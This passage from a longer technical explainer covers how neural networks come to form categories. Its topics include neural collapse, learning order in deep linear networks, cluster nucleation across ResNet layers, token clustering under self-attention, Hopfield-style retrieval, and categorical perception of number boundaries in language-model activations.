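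Uneven spacing also raises the loss. If the three weight vectors and their classes point at 0, 90 and 225 degrees instead, the average loss is 0.125. The loss rises more for the two classes that are only 90 degrees apart than it falls for the third class, which has more room. Evening out the angles leads to NC2. NC3 arises because a weight vector of limited length gives its own class the largest lead over the others when it points along that class's mean.

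The argument depends on limiting the weights. If the weight vectors were ten times as long, the loss would be close to zero for both the even and the uneven arrangement. Kothapalli explains that once a network classifies everything correctly, scaling up its scores can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so infinitely many arrangements do equally well. Weight decay prevents this by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The evenly spaced arrangement is then the best solution because it gets the largest leads from weights of limited size.

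This model does not depend on what the images show, so randomly swapping labels between images would change which activations belong together but not the shape of the best arrangement.

### From free activations to whole networks

A real network can't place each image's activations independently, because the same weights produce all of them. Proving that clusters would be best if activations could go anywhere therefore doesn't show that the best weights produce clusters. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, prove that they do in some deep ResNets and transformers, where each block adds its result to a running vector. As the number of blocks grows, every global optimum, meaning a setting of the weights with the lowest possible loss including weight decay, comes closer to full collapse.

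The proof relies on the fact that, when squared weights are penalized, many small changes incur a smaller total penalty than one large change. Suppose each layer multiplies a number by 1 + x, with a penalty of x², and together the layers have to multiply it by e, about 2.72. A single layer needs x = 1.72, for a penalty of 2.95. Ten layers need x = 0.105 each, for a total penalty of 0.11, and a hundred layers reduce the total to 0.01. A very deep network can therefore move its activations to wherever they should be with almost no penalty. That leaves the loss and the penalty on the final step to minimize, which is the problem that the unconstrained-features model describes. Súkeník and colleagues also prove that every global optimum of that simplified problem is fully collapsed.

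The theorem assumes that each class has the same number of examples and that identical inputs have identical labels. It also requires the network to have a rescaling step that fixes the length of its activations. Its simplest form applies to blocks whose MLP has one weight matrix, but most transformers have two. For those, Súkeník and colleagues need weight decay in the earlier layers to weaken as depth increases, and they know of data for which collapse fails if that weight decay stays constant. The distance from full collapse shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of blocks, so making a network four times as deep only about halves the distance.

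Attention alone can gather tokens into groups, but the proof hardly uses this effect. In the network that Súkeník and colleagues construct, the first attention layer records which tokens came before, and later blocks move the training examples to their places one at a time. A network built this way could separate the training data perfectly without learning anything that applies to new data.

A theorem about the lowest loss also doesn't show that training reaches it. Gradient descent, the usual method, follows the slope of the loss from wherever the network starts, and it could stop somewhere else. Proofs exist that it reaches collapse in the unconstrained-features model, and Súkeník and colleagues cite some for complete networks under stronger conditions, such as very wide networks that end in at least two purely linear layers. They also trained networks of 2 to 34 blocks on digits, small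 photographs and film reviews, and the measures of NC1, NC2 and NC3 improved with depth. Some of the text runs were unstable, and the results include only the runs that converged.

### When the classes are next tokens

A language model is also a classifier, since it predicts the next token and is usually trained with cross-entropy loss. But it violates the conditions for neural collapse. It has far more classes than dimensions, so its class means can't all be at equal angles. Some tokens are much more common than others. Training also usually stops after a few passes through the data, long before the model could predict every token correctly.

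The same text can also have several continuations. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, give the example of children's stories that begin "Once upon a time", where a comma comes next in only three-quarters of cases. The model computes the same activation after those words each time, so the best it can do is give the comma a probability of about 0.75. That activation belongs to the class "comma" in some stories and to other classes in the rest. If every class shrank to one point, these classes would have to share a point, and the model could no longer tell them apart in other contexts. Súkeník and colleagues therefore don't expect collapse in models trained to predict the next token, except in some symmetric cases. The problem didn't arise with their film reviews, because each review had one label.

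Wu and Papyan tested how close language models come anyway. They trained small transformers on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 29,233 different tokens. The models had activations of 64 to 1,024 numbers, 1 to 12 layers, and up to 205 million parameters. They trained the models for one, three or ten epochs, with weaker or stronger weight decay. The main comparison covers 230 models.

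| property | result in larger and longer-trained models |
|---|---|
| NC1, tight classes | normalised variation within classes fell sharply |
| NC2, equal angles | average overlap between class means fell to about 0.001, but became more uneven |
| NC3, weights along class means | no consistent alignment |
| NC4, nearest class mean | agreement with the model's own choice rose, far above chance |

Class means did spread more evenly over a sphere by another measure, which uses the distances between them. Together with NC4, this suggests that larger models come closer to having one region per token, even though they cannot achieve the exact geometry.

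The NC1 result calls for some caution because Wu and Papyan divide the variance within a pair of classes by the fourth power of the distance between the class means, instead of the usual square. Doubling every activation would therefore cut the measure to a quarter without making the clusters any tighter relative to the gaps between them. The class means did grow longer as models became wider and trained for more time, so larger activations could explain part of the reported fall.

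Size alone could make a model both more collapsed and better at prediction. To check this, Wu and Papyan compared 21 two-layer models that differed only in the random order of their training data. Agreement with the nearest class mean accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in loss on new text (p = 0.0001), and tightness within classes accounted for 19 per cent (p = 0.0485). Equality of lengths accounted for only 3 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. These are correlations among small models trained for a single epoch, and they don't show that collapse improves prediction.

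### Why broad distinctions come first

Training tends to end in neural collapse, with every class equally far from every other, but some distinctions appear earlier in training than others. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived the order exactly for a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix of weights and the result by another, with no nonlinear function in between. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix could, but it learns differently.

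The network receives an item, such as a canary, and has to predict its properties, such as being able to fly. Saxe and colleagues use a standard technique, the singular value decomposition, to split the correlations between items and properties into separate distinctions. Each distinction contrasts some items with others, such as animals with plants, and has a strength s, which is larger when more properties follow the contrast.

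Suppose the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The two animals share 15 properties, the two plants share 15 others, and every item has two properties of its own. The distinction between animals and plants is four times as strong as the one between the canary and the salmon, so we can use s = 4 for the first and s = 1 for the second.

Let a be how much of a distinction the network has learned so far, starting from a small value a₀ and ending at s. Both matrices have to contain the distinction before it affects the output, and each learns in proportion to what the other already contains. As a result, a grows at the rate 2a(s − a)/τ, where the constant τ sets the time scale and depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. Growth is slow at first because a is small, then fast, then slow again as a approaches s. The solution is

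a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

If a₀ is a small number ε, the time needed to get within ε of s is

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε).

The logarithm changes slowly, so the time is roughly proportional to 1/s. With ε = 0.001, the distinction between animals and plants takes 2.1τ and the one between canary and salmon takes 6.9τ.

| time | animal or plant (s = 4) | canary or salmon (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
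| τ | 43% learned | 1% learned |
| 2τ | almost 100% | 5% |
| 4τ | almost 100% | 75% |
| 7τ | almost 100% | almost 100% |

At 2τ, the network treats the canary and the salmon almost alike, so it has a category of animals in the third of the senses in which a representation can contain one. If 1 means that an item flies and 0 that it doesn't, the network predicts 0.53 for the canary and 0.47 for the salmon. The salmon's value rises to nearly 0.5 before it falls towards 0. Saxe and colleagues compare such temporary errors with those of young children who believe that worms have bones.

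In a network with a single matrix, by contrast, both distinctions are about 63 per cent complete after a time τ, whatever their strength, so there is no stage at which only the broad category is present. The order of learning comes from both the network's depth and the structure of the data.

The solution assumes a linear network, small starting weights and uncorrelated inputs. Real networks are not linear, but an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network, which Saxe and colleagues compared with their solution, went through the same stages. It first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items.

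### Sudden clusters across the layers

Categories also appear in sequence as an image passes through a trained network's layers. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, followed 90,000 photographs from 300 ImageNet classes through ResNet152, a classifier with about 150 layers. At each layer, they estimated the density of activations around each image's activation, found the density peaks, and merged two peaks if the dip between them could be due to chance. They compared the peaks with the class labels only afterwards.

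| layer | main clusters |
|---|---|
| input | mostly light images and mostly dark images |
| 34 | a single cluster |
| 97 to 142 | mostly animals and mostly artefacts |
| 145 | smaller groups split off, such as spiders, dogs and four-wheeled vehicles |
| 148 | many more groups, some with a single class, such as piggy banks |
| 152 | roughly one cluster per class |

The network first discards the difference between light and dark images, which is of little use for predicting the labels. It then forms new clusters, broad ones first and finer ones later. Most of the change happens near the end. At layer 142, an average of 10 per cent of an image's 30 nearest neighbours belonged to its own class. Within about ten more layers, the average rose to 72 per cent. Doimo and colleagues compare this to nucleation, when crystals suddenly start to form in a liquid.

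Whether the change is sudden depends on what researchers measure. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, also trained linear probes on the same network, and their accuracy rose almost steadily from layer to layer. A probe can separate two kinds of image without a gap between them, so the information that distinguishes the classes can build up gradually even though the clusters form quickly.

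The data and the network's design also affect how clusters form. Doimo and colleagues saw a sharp transition only with ImageNet, and smoother changes with MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each. In a Vision Transformer, Doimo found that clusters appeared gradually from the middle layers on. That network ended with about 605 clusters for the 300 classes, while ResNet152 ended with 354.

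The number of clusters also depends partly on the method used to find them. At one layer of VGG19, another classifier, the animal and artefact groups moved closer together without mixing. The division between them seemed to disappear because the dip between their peaks no longer passed the statistical threshold, which the researcher sets, so the program merged the peaks.

At the output of ResNet152, clusters for similar dog breeds lay close together, and the animal clusters formed something like a family tree. Full neural collapse would have erased this pattern by making all class means equally far apart, so the network had formed class clusters without reaching NC2.

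Doimo and colleagues found evidence that activations at layer 97 cluster into animals and artefacts, but they did not alter an activation there to test whether later layers use this division.

### Did the people who wrote the labels supply the categories?

One could object that the clusters only reproduce categories that people supplied. The makers of ImageNet chose categories such as "piggy bank" and sorted the photographs into them. In Lerchner's terms, they were the mapmakers, and training copied their categories into the network.

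In neural collapse, the labels fix the number of classes and which training images belong to each. In the unconstrained-features model, the best arrangement of the clusters would have the same shape even if the labels were random. Earlier experiments cited by Doimo found that large networks can fit randomly labeled training images without error, but then do no better than guessing on new images. Collapse in the training data is therefore weak evidence that a category exists outside the labels.

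In the same experiments, networks trained with ordinary labels classify many new images correctly without being given labels for them. They can only do this if images of the same class resemble each other in some way that the network can detect. Labels can't supply that resemblance, so the images and the network's design determine which human-chosen categories a network can learn to apply to new images.

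The labels also don't group classes into broader categories such as dogs or animals. In training, the label for a photograph of a Samoyed is a 1 for that class and a 0 for all the others, so "keeshond" is as wrong an answer as "ship". The clusters of animals and artefacts at layer 97 must therefore come from what the images have in common and from how the network processes them. People still influenced the clusters indirectly by choosing the photographs. About 95 per cent of the images in this part of ImageNet show either animals or artefacts, split almost evenly, and a different selection might have produced different large clusters.

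Saxe and colleagues' networks have no category labels at all, only items and their properties. In one simulation, 1,000 items had 1,600 possible properties, and three hidden groups of items tended to share certain properties. The table of items and properties looked like noise, yet the network's internal states formed three clusters. Whether training finds such a group depends on a quantity that Saxe and colleagues call coherence:

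coherence = signal-to-noise ratio × (items in the group × shared properties) / √(all items × all properties).

The signal-to-noise ratio measures how much more common the properties are inside the group than outside it. The network doesn't learn a category if its coherence is below 1. If the ratio is 1, a group of 40 items with 40 shared properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it, but a group of 30 items with 30 shared properties has a coherence of only 0.71. People still decide which properties to record, but they don't have to name the groups. The threshold determines which ones the network can learn.

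Language models are an intermediate case. Their "labels" are the next tokens in ordinary text, so no one annotates the examples. But the words in that text already divide the world into kinds, and the tokeniser's designers fix the list of possible labels.

Images allow a stricter test, because a network can learn from pixels without words. Doimo used the same 300 classes to examine Image GPT, a transformer trained to generate images without labels. At layer 20, 35 per cent of an image's 30 nearest neighbours belonged to its own class, compared with about 0.3 per cent expected by chance. AlexNet, an early classifier trained on labels, reached 37 per cent at its output. In Image GPT, the figure fell to zero by the last layer, where the network has to produce pixels again.

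The clusters in Image GPT, however, did not correspond to the 300 classes at any layer. Images of the same class lay near each other without forming separate groups, so someone separating Samoyeds from keeshonds would still have to choose a boundary. Around layer 20, most clusters of 100 to 3,000 images were more than 95 per cent animals or more than 95 per cent objects, so a broad division appeared without labels. This is only one network, but it suggests that labels matter most for separating fine categories.

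## Can attention alone gather tokens into groups?

Neural collapse requires a long training run and many labelled examples. The tokens of a single prompt can also cluster as they pass through a transformer's layers, and in simplified models they do so even with untrained weights. Attention adds to each token's vector a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. When the softmax gives the largest weights to tokens that are already similar, those tokens become more similar.

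### Tokens as points on a sphere

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, treat the tokens of a prompt as points moving on a sphere. The sphere stands in for a transformer's rescaling step, which keeps every vector at about the same length. Depth in the network becomes time, t, as if the layers were many tiny steps of one continuous movement. Token i has a position xᵢ, a vector of length 1, and moves at the velocity

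dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ(Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V xⱼ), with aᵢⱼ = exp(b Qxᵢ·Kxⱼ) / Σₖ exp(b Qxᵢ·Kxₖ).

The sums run over all n tokens, including token i itself. Q, K and V are the query, key and value matrices, which a real transformer learns during training. Q and K determine how well two tokens match, and V determines what one token contributes to another. The inverse temperature, b, sets how strongly the softmax favours the best match. Pᵢ removes the part of the pull that points along xᵢ, because that part would move the token off the sphere.

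Most of the theory uses the case where Q, K and V are all the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The match between two tokens is then the cosine of the angle between them. If there are only two tokens, at an angle θ, each gives the other the weight

w = exp(b cos θ) / (exp(b) + exp(b cos θ)).

Pᵢ removes the part along xᵢ, leaving a pull of length w sin θ from the other token. Each token moves toward the other at this speed, so the angle between them shrinks at the rate 2w sin θ.

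| angle | rate with b = 1 | rate with b = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 60° | 0.65 | 0.019 |
| 90° | 0.54 | 0.00025 |
| 120° | 0.32 | 0.0000024 |

The rates are in radians per unit of time. With b = 1, tokens that start at right angles come within 10 degrees of each other after 2.9 units. With b = 9, they take about 465 units, and 98 per cent of that time is spent closing the first 30 degrees. Two tokens that start 30 degrees apart come within 10 degrees in 1.5 units.

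With many tokens and a large b, nearby tokens therefore merge quickly into several clusters. These clusters hardly move for a very long time before they merge too, so this state is called metastable. In simulations on a circle, Geshkovski and colleagues saw two lasting clusters with b = 4 and three with b = 9. If one layer counts as one unit of time, a network with 100 layers would stop long before two tokens at right angles had merged at b = 9.

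### One cluster in the end, several on the way

According to the main theorem, all the tokens eventually meet at one point. This holds for any number of tokens and any b of zero or more, in three or more dimensions, from almost every starting arrangement. The exceptions, such as two exactly opposite tokens, have zero probability if the starting positions are random.

The proof uses an energy, the average of exp(b xᵢ·xⱼ) over all pairs of tokens, which never falls as the tokens move and is highest when they all coincide. The tokens must approach some resting arrangement. In every resting arrangement other than a single cluster, some small nudge to the tokens raises the energy, so almost all starting positions lead to a single cluster. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, reports that a recent proof extends the theorem to the circle. He adds that infinitely many tokens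 can still end in several clusters on the circle if b is large.

Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, prove that several clusters can last a long time on the way. They assume that the tokens start inside a few caps on the sphere, each narrow compared with the gaps between them. The tokens in each cap soon become almost identical, and they stay near their cap for at least

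(ε/n) exp((1 − α)b)

units of time. Here ε measures the size of a cap, and α is the largest cosine between points in two different caps, after enlarging each a little. If α is 0.2, raising b from 5 to 10 makes the guaranteed time about 55 times longer. In a simulation of five tokens on a circle with b = 4, two groups had formed by about time 9 and lasted until about time 356.

The metastability theorem assumes that tokens already lie in separate groups, so it explains how attention tightens and preserves groups but not how they form from scattered tokens. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2024) cites a separate proof that tokens spread almost evenly over the sphere form loose clusters, but these are not tight enough for the metastability theorem to apply.

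### Causal attention

Models that generate text usually have causal attention, in which each token receives contributions only from itself and earlier tokens. If V is the identity, the first token never moves. Karagodin and colleagues prove that, from almost every starting arrangement, all the other tokens converge to the first token's position, whatever Q and K are. The energy argument fails because later tokens don't influence earlier ones, so they add tokens to the proof one at a time.

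Here too, several clusters form first and last a long time. In one simulation with b = 64, 200 tokens on a circle had formed seven clusters by time 150, and these had barely moved by time 500. A token that starts far enough from every earlier token hardly moves at first, and it tends to become a centre that later tokens gather around. Karagodin and colleagues compare this to a parking problem in which cars arrive one by one and need a minimum gap. The gap shrinks as b grows, and on a circle the number of centres grows in proportion to √b. The same vector can therefore become the centre of a group if it appears near the start of a prompt, but would join an existing group if it appeared later. Karagodin and colleagues have not proved that the other tokens arrive before the centres drift away.

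Other value matrices can lead to two final clusters. If V stretches one direction, ξ, more than any other, each token tends to turn towards ξ or its opposite, −ξ. Karagodin and colleagues conjectured that every token ends at ξ or −ξ if the eigenvalues of V, its stretching factors, are all positive and different. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves part of this conjecture when Q and K have a special form and the value matrices, which may change with depth, always stretch along the same perpendicular directions.

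The main theorem of Nguyen and colleagues also assumes that all the earlier tokens have settled at ξ or −ξ. The next token then repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to one of the two points, except on at most one path, but the theorem doesn't prove that it stays there. They also give an example with a negative largest eigenvalue in which the second token settles elsewhere. They say their assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly in trained models. Their simulations used random weights. In one, 64 tokens in a plane passed through 5,000 identical blocks and tended to form two opposite clusters.

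### How many groupings can attention hold in place?

Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, study N tokens in N dimensions. At each layer, 70 per cent of a token's vector is added to 30 per cent of a weighted average of the other tokens' vectors, and the result is rescaled to the original length. The weights depend on a score for each pair of tokens, which is b√N times the cosine between their vectors.

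In this model, the stability of a cluster depends on its overlap gap Δ, which is 1 minus the cosine between the cluster and its nearest neighbour. With N tokens, the share of attention that goes to other clusters is at most about N exp(−b√N Δ). For b = 1 and a gap of 0.5, this bound is about 0.0001 with 1,024 tokens and 5 × 10⁻¹¹ with 4,096. As N goes to infinity, any division of the tokens into clusters of two or more tokens becomes a resting state, provided the gaps do not shrink to zero. Small disturbances inside a cluster die out, so these states are attractors.

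The attractors range from a few large clusters to thousands of pairs, and the tokens' starting positions determine which attractor they reach. A whole cluster can also rotate slightly and nothing pushes it back, much as two k-means centres can rotate around an evenly filled circle. With a finite number of tokens, the clusters still merge slowly, but the time this takes grows exponentially with b√N Δ.

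Gao and colleagues also started from random vectors. When b was small, nearly all the tokens aligned. Above a threshold, one large cluster formed alongside many tiny ones, and at still higher values only tiny ones remained. The number of groups therefore depends on how sharp attention is, even when the tokens start out ungrouped.

### Attention as retrieval from memory

A Hopfield network is a model of memory that stores patterns as low points in an energy landscape. As *On Sparse Modern Hopfield Model* (2023) explains, a new state moves downhill to a nearby low point, which retrieves the stored pattern most similar to it. In the modern version with continuous states, a state y changes at each step to

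new y = Σᵢ pᵢ exp(b pᵢ·y) / Σₖ exp(b pₖ·y),

where the pᵢ are the stored patterns. *Modern Hopfield Networks and Attention for Immune Repertoire Classification* (2020) identifies this as the formula for transformer attention, with y as the query and the patterns supplying the keys and values. The patterns stay fixed while y moves, whereas in the sphere model all the tokens move at once.

If the patterns are the numbers 1 and −1, the formula becomes new y = tanh(by). With b = 2, this is the earlier example of an attractor, and y settles close to one pattern or the other. When b is 1 or less, y settles at 0, the average of the two patterns.

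Adding a third pattern shows how a state can settle on a group. Suppose the patterns lie at 10, −10 and 180 degrees on a circle of radius 1. With b = 0.5, every state settles at the same point, between all three patterns. With b = 5, there are two attractors, one midway between the two similar patterns and one close to the pattern at 180 degrees. The similar patterns get separate attractors only when b exceeds about 33, and by b = 100 each of those attractors lies almost exactly on its pattern. Raising b splits groups much as lowering the temperature does in Rose's annealing.

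The grouping also depends on the scale of the vectors. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) shows that allowing longer patterns shrinks the groups that share an attractor, so a network's rescaling steps can change the grouping even if b stays the same. *Sequence Learning Using Equilibrium Propagation* (2022) describes a model with a deliberately small b, usually 1 divided by the square root of the patterns' dimension, so that a state can settle on a blend of several patterns. Ordinary transformers scale their attention scores by the same factor.

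A transformer makes only one such update in each layer, and the next layer usually has different weights. *CLOOB* (2021) explains that one update is enough when the patterns are far apart, because the retrieval error falls exponentially with their separation. When patterns are close together, the state may not reach an attractor before the patterns change.

### What happens in trained transformers

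The most direct measurement comes from ALBERT XLarge v2, a language model that uses the same weights at every layer, as in the simplest theory. Geshkovski and colleagues gave it one randomly chosen Wikipedia paragraph and calculated the cosine between every pair of tokens at different depths. The number of cosines close to 1 grew through the 24th and last layer, and it kept growing when they extended the network to 48 layers.

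The result comes from a single prompt. ALBERT also has feed-forward layers (MLPs), so attention may not be the only cause. A rising share of cosines near 1 shows that tokens became more alike, but not which tokens joined which group or what they had in common. Other researchers have reported similar convergence under names such as "over-smoothing" and "rank collapse", and usually treat it as a fault because it erases differences the model may need.

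Not every attention head in a trained model draws tokens together. Karagodin and colleagues examined the value matrices of ALBERT's attention heads and found some whose largest eigenvalue is negative. In the simplified theory, such a matrix makes tokens repel one another and spread into clouds.

Nguyen and colleagues offer fine-tuning results as further evidence that the value matrix, V, shapes token movement. In an earlier experiment with GPT-3, adapting Q and V gave 73.7 per cent accuracy in writing database queries, compared with 71.4 per cent for adapting Q and K. Both choices scored 91.3 per cent on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The experiment did not measure the tokens' positions, so its results are weak evidence about clusters.

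Feed-forward layers could also undo the clustering. In *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026) add trainable feed-forward layers to a model with fixed attention weights, a little random noise and a very large number of tokens. Training lowers the sum of a loss at the final layer and a penalty on large feed-forward weights. Attention can gather the tokens in the early layers without adding to the penalty, but keeping them apart through the middle layers would add a lot to it. The solution with the lowest sum therefore leaves the tokens clustered through the middle layers and uses the feed-forward layers near the end to move them where the loss is lower.

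Isobe and colleagues prove that a single training step can produce this late escape. They also prove that, with the best possible weights, the tokens stay close to a clustered state through the middle layers. They rely on simulations for the training in between. Image GPT showed a similar rise and fall across its layers, although Doimo compared different images rather than tokens within one input.

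### Is a group of tokens a category?

Even in a simulation, the number of groups can depend on how researchers define a group. *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention* (2026) describes a state with 21 tight clusters and four looser groups of three tokens each. If tokens count as linked when they attend to each other strongly enough, there are 25 clusters. If they count as linked only when they point in almost the same direction, the looser groups split into 12 single tokens, and the total rises to 33.

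Tight clusters leave less room for such choices. If attention brings two different tokens to nearly the same point, later layers receive nearly the same vector for both and will usually treat them alike. In that sense the dynamics divide the tokens' starting positions into categories without anyone outside the model having to draw the boundaries. In Lerchner's terms, this still counts as settling, not as having symbols.

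A category such as *past tense* also has to apply to more than one prompt. In neural collapse, new images can join the clusters that training formed. In the identity-matrix model, however, the clusters depend on which other tokens are present and, under causal attention, on their order, so the same vector could join different groups in different prompts. Rotating all the starting vectors by the same angle also rotates the clusters, because the weights don't tie a group to a particular position.

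The two-cluster regime comes closer to a lasting category, because ξ depends on the value matrix and is the same for every prompt. Training could in principle produce a direction that separates useful kinds of token. To test this, researchers would have to check whether the tokens near ξ share a property across many prompts, and whether moving a token to the opposite side changes the model's output.

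## Do networks sharpen category boundaries, and are they the boundaries people use?

People divide some continuous ranges into categories, and they notice differences near the category boundaries more easily than equal differences within a category. Psychologists call this categorical perception. Researchers can look for a similar effect in a network by changing an input in equal steps along a continuum and checking whether some steps change the network's response more than others. This test can reveal categories even where the activations form no clusters.

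### Three signs from experiments on speech

Alvin Liberman and three colleagues demonstrated the effect in 1957 with artificial speech. They altered one acoustic property of a syllable in small steps, so that its first consonant went from b to d to g. Listeners' answers switched quite abruptly from one consonant to the next. In another task, listeners heard two of the sounds, then one of them again, and had to say which had been repeated. They did this much better when the two sounds lay on either side of a point where their answers had switched.

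Such a peak could simply reflect the names. Suppose a listener remembers only whether each sound was a b or a d, and guesses when A and B got the same name. If the chance of hearing a b is p for one sound and q for the other, the listener is right with probability

½ + ½(p − q)².

A listener who tells two sounds apart only by name will do little better than guessing if both sounds usually get the same name. If the chances of giving each sound that name are 98 and 90 per cent, the listener is right 50.3 per cent of the time. If they are 90 and 10 per cent, the listener is right 82 per cent of the time. Better discrimination at a boundary is therefore more informative if it exceeds what the names alone predict.

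The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who edited a book on the subject in 1987, described categorical perception as a warping of similarity, with distances shrinking inside a category and growing between categories. Drawing on this literature, Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, lists three signs:

- identification changes sharply at the boundary;
- discrimination peaks there, by more than identification predicts;
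- stimuli on opposite sides are farther apart, as the perceiver represents them, than equally spaced stimuli on one side.

Psychologists have to infer the last of these from behaviour. In a network, researchers can calculate the distances from the activations.

### Why learning a category stretches its boundary

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, explain why a classifier should develop this kind of stretching. They start from the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the inputs that could occur. Apart from a constant, it is the sum of two costs. The decoding cost measures how far the network's output probabilities are from the best ones that could be worked out from its last hidden layer. The coding cost is

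I(category; input) − I(category; activations),

where I is again the information that one quantity carries about another. Processing an input can't add information about its category, so the coding cost is never below zero. Training lowers it by making the activations carry more information about the category.

To see what this does to distances, suppose that the category depends on a single property x of the input, such as a position along a series of images that runs from a handwritten 4 to a handwritten 9. If the layer is wide and its activations are only slightly noisy, the noise destroys an amount of information about the category equal to

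½ × the average of F_cat(x) / F_code(x).

Both terms are Fisher information, which measures how strongly probabilities respond to a small change in some quantity. F_code measures how much the activations respond to a small change in x, compared with their noise. F_cat measures how much the category probabilities respond. With two categories, where p is the probability of one of them,

F_cat = (slope of p)² / (p(1 − p)).

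For example, if the values of x in two equally common categories follow bell curves with means of −1 and 1, each with a variance of 0.5, the probability that an item at x belongs to the upper category is 1/(1 + e^(−4x)).

| x | probability of the upper category | F_cat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| 1.5 | 0.998 | 0.04 |

A small error about x matters most at 0, where it can change the best answer, and hardly at all at 1.5. Suppose inputs at x = 0 and x = 1 are equally common, and the network has 20 units of F_code to share between them. Because errors matter less at x = 1, the best split gives 15.8 units to x = 0 and 4.2 to x = 1, which loses a quarter less information than an even split. Nearby inputs become easier to tell apart with the square root of F_code, so a small step at the boundary, x = 0, becomes nearly twice as noticeable as the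 same step at x = 1.

The best allocation depends on what limits the network's sensitivity. Under one limit that Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal consider, F_code should equal F_cat everywhere. They also show that if one category is more spread out than the other, the peak moves off the boundary towards that category, though usually not far.

In the earlier example of a steep readout, the activations were evenly spaced and only the last step treated the two sides of the boundary differently. Here, equal changes in the input produce unequal changes in the activations themselves.

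Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal checked this in small networks. They trained one, with two hidden layers of 32 units, on points in a plane drawn from three overlapping clouds. After training, its last hidden layer was most sensitive to changes in the input near the borders between clouds, and to changes straight across a border. Another network learned to recognise all ten digits in MNIST. They then used a separate autoencoder to compress an image of a 4 and an image of a 9, and rebuilt 31 images along the path between the compressed versions. The trained network's sensitivity peaked around the images where its answer changed from 4 to 9. A path from 1 to 7 and a network with four hidden layers gave similar results. Many individual units responded smoothly along the path and changed most steeply near the transition, so the peak came from many gradual responses rather than from units that switch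 on and off.

These results fit with neural collapse. If a network maps the images of each class close to one point, a series of images that runs from one class to another has to cover most of the distance between the two points in a few steps.

The theory assumes that the network is trained on the full distribution of inputs rather than a limited set of examples, though Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal think its conclusions hold beyond the cases their proof covers. The theory also applies regardless of who or what set the boundary. If the people who labelled MNIST had drawn the line between 4 and 9 somewhere else, the network should have stretched a different part of the path. A stretched boundary is therefore evidence that a distinction mattered in training, but it doesn't show why the distinction mattered.

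### A break between 9 and 10

Language models aren't given labels for kinds of number, but the numerals in their training text gain a digit at 10 and at 100. Cacioli tested whether the models' activations change abruptly at those points, using five instruction-tuned models from five families and the base version of Llama-3-8B. The models had between 3.8 and 9.2 billion parameters.

He put the numbers from 4 to 20 into sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", averaged each number's activations over four sentences, and calculated the cosine distance between every pair of numbers at every layer. He then compared these distances with the predictions of two models. The continuous model predicts a distance of |log x − log y| between x and y, and the boundary model adds 1 to this if x and y lie on opposite sides of 10.

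With natural logarithms, 4 and 9 are 0.81 apart in both models, while 9 and 10 are 0.11 apart in the continuous model and 1.11 apart in the boundary model. The boundary model therefore predicts that 9 is farther from 10 than from 4. Cacioli fixed the extra 1 in advance, so the boundary model had no parameter to tune. He measured fit by the rank correlation between predicted and actual distances. The table gives the boundary model's average advantage in this correlation over the continuous model, in the range of layers he chose for the main test.

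| model | at 10 | at 100 | between hot and cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.023 | 0.319 | −0.062 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.060 | 0.268 | −0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.063 | 0.279 | −0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.035 | 0.162 | −0.009 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.087 | 0.476 | −0.039 |
| Llama-3-8B, not instruction-tuned | 0.032 | 0.305 | −0.069 |

The boundary model fitted better at 10 and at 100 in all of those layers in all six models. The advantage at 10 was modest because the continuous model already fitted well. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best correlation was 0.921 with the continuous model and 0.940 with the boundary. In a more direct analysis of the break, the step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step elsewhere in the series, whereas a step at 15 was about average.

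As controls, Cacioli moved the supposed boundary to 15 and to 150. At 15, the continuous model fitted better in all six networks. At 150, the boundary model fitted slightly better, by 0.012 to 0.042. In another control, he used temperatures and placed the boundary at about 22 °C, where people might switch from "cold" to "hot". The continuous model again fitted better on average in every network.

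He also replaced the numbers with 17 invented words, such as "glorp" and "blicket". When the prompt gave their order, the boundary model gained between 0.004 and 0.017 at the position that corresponded to 10, although nothing about the words changed there. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct the gain was 0.012, about half the gain with real numbers at 10. The effect at 100 is much too large to come from whatever caused these gains with invented words.

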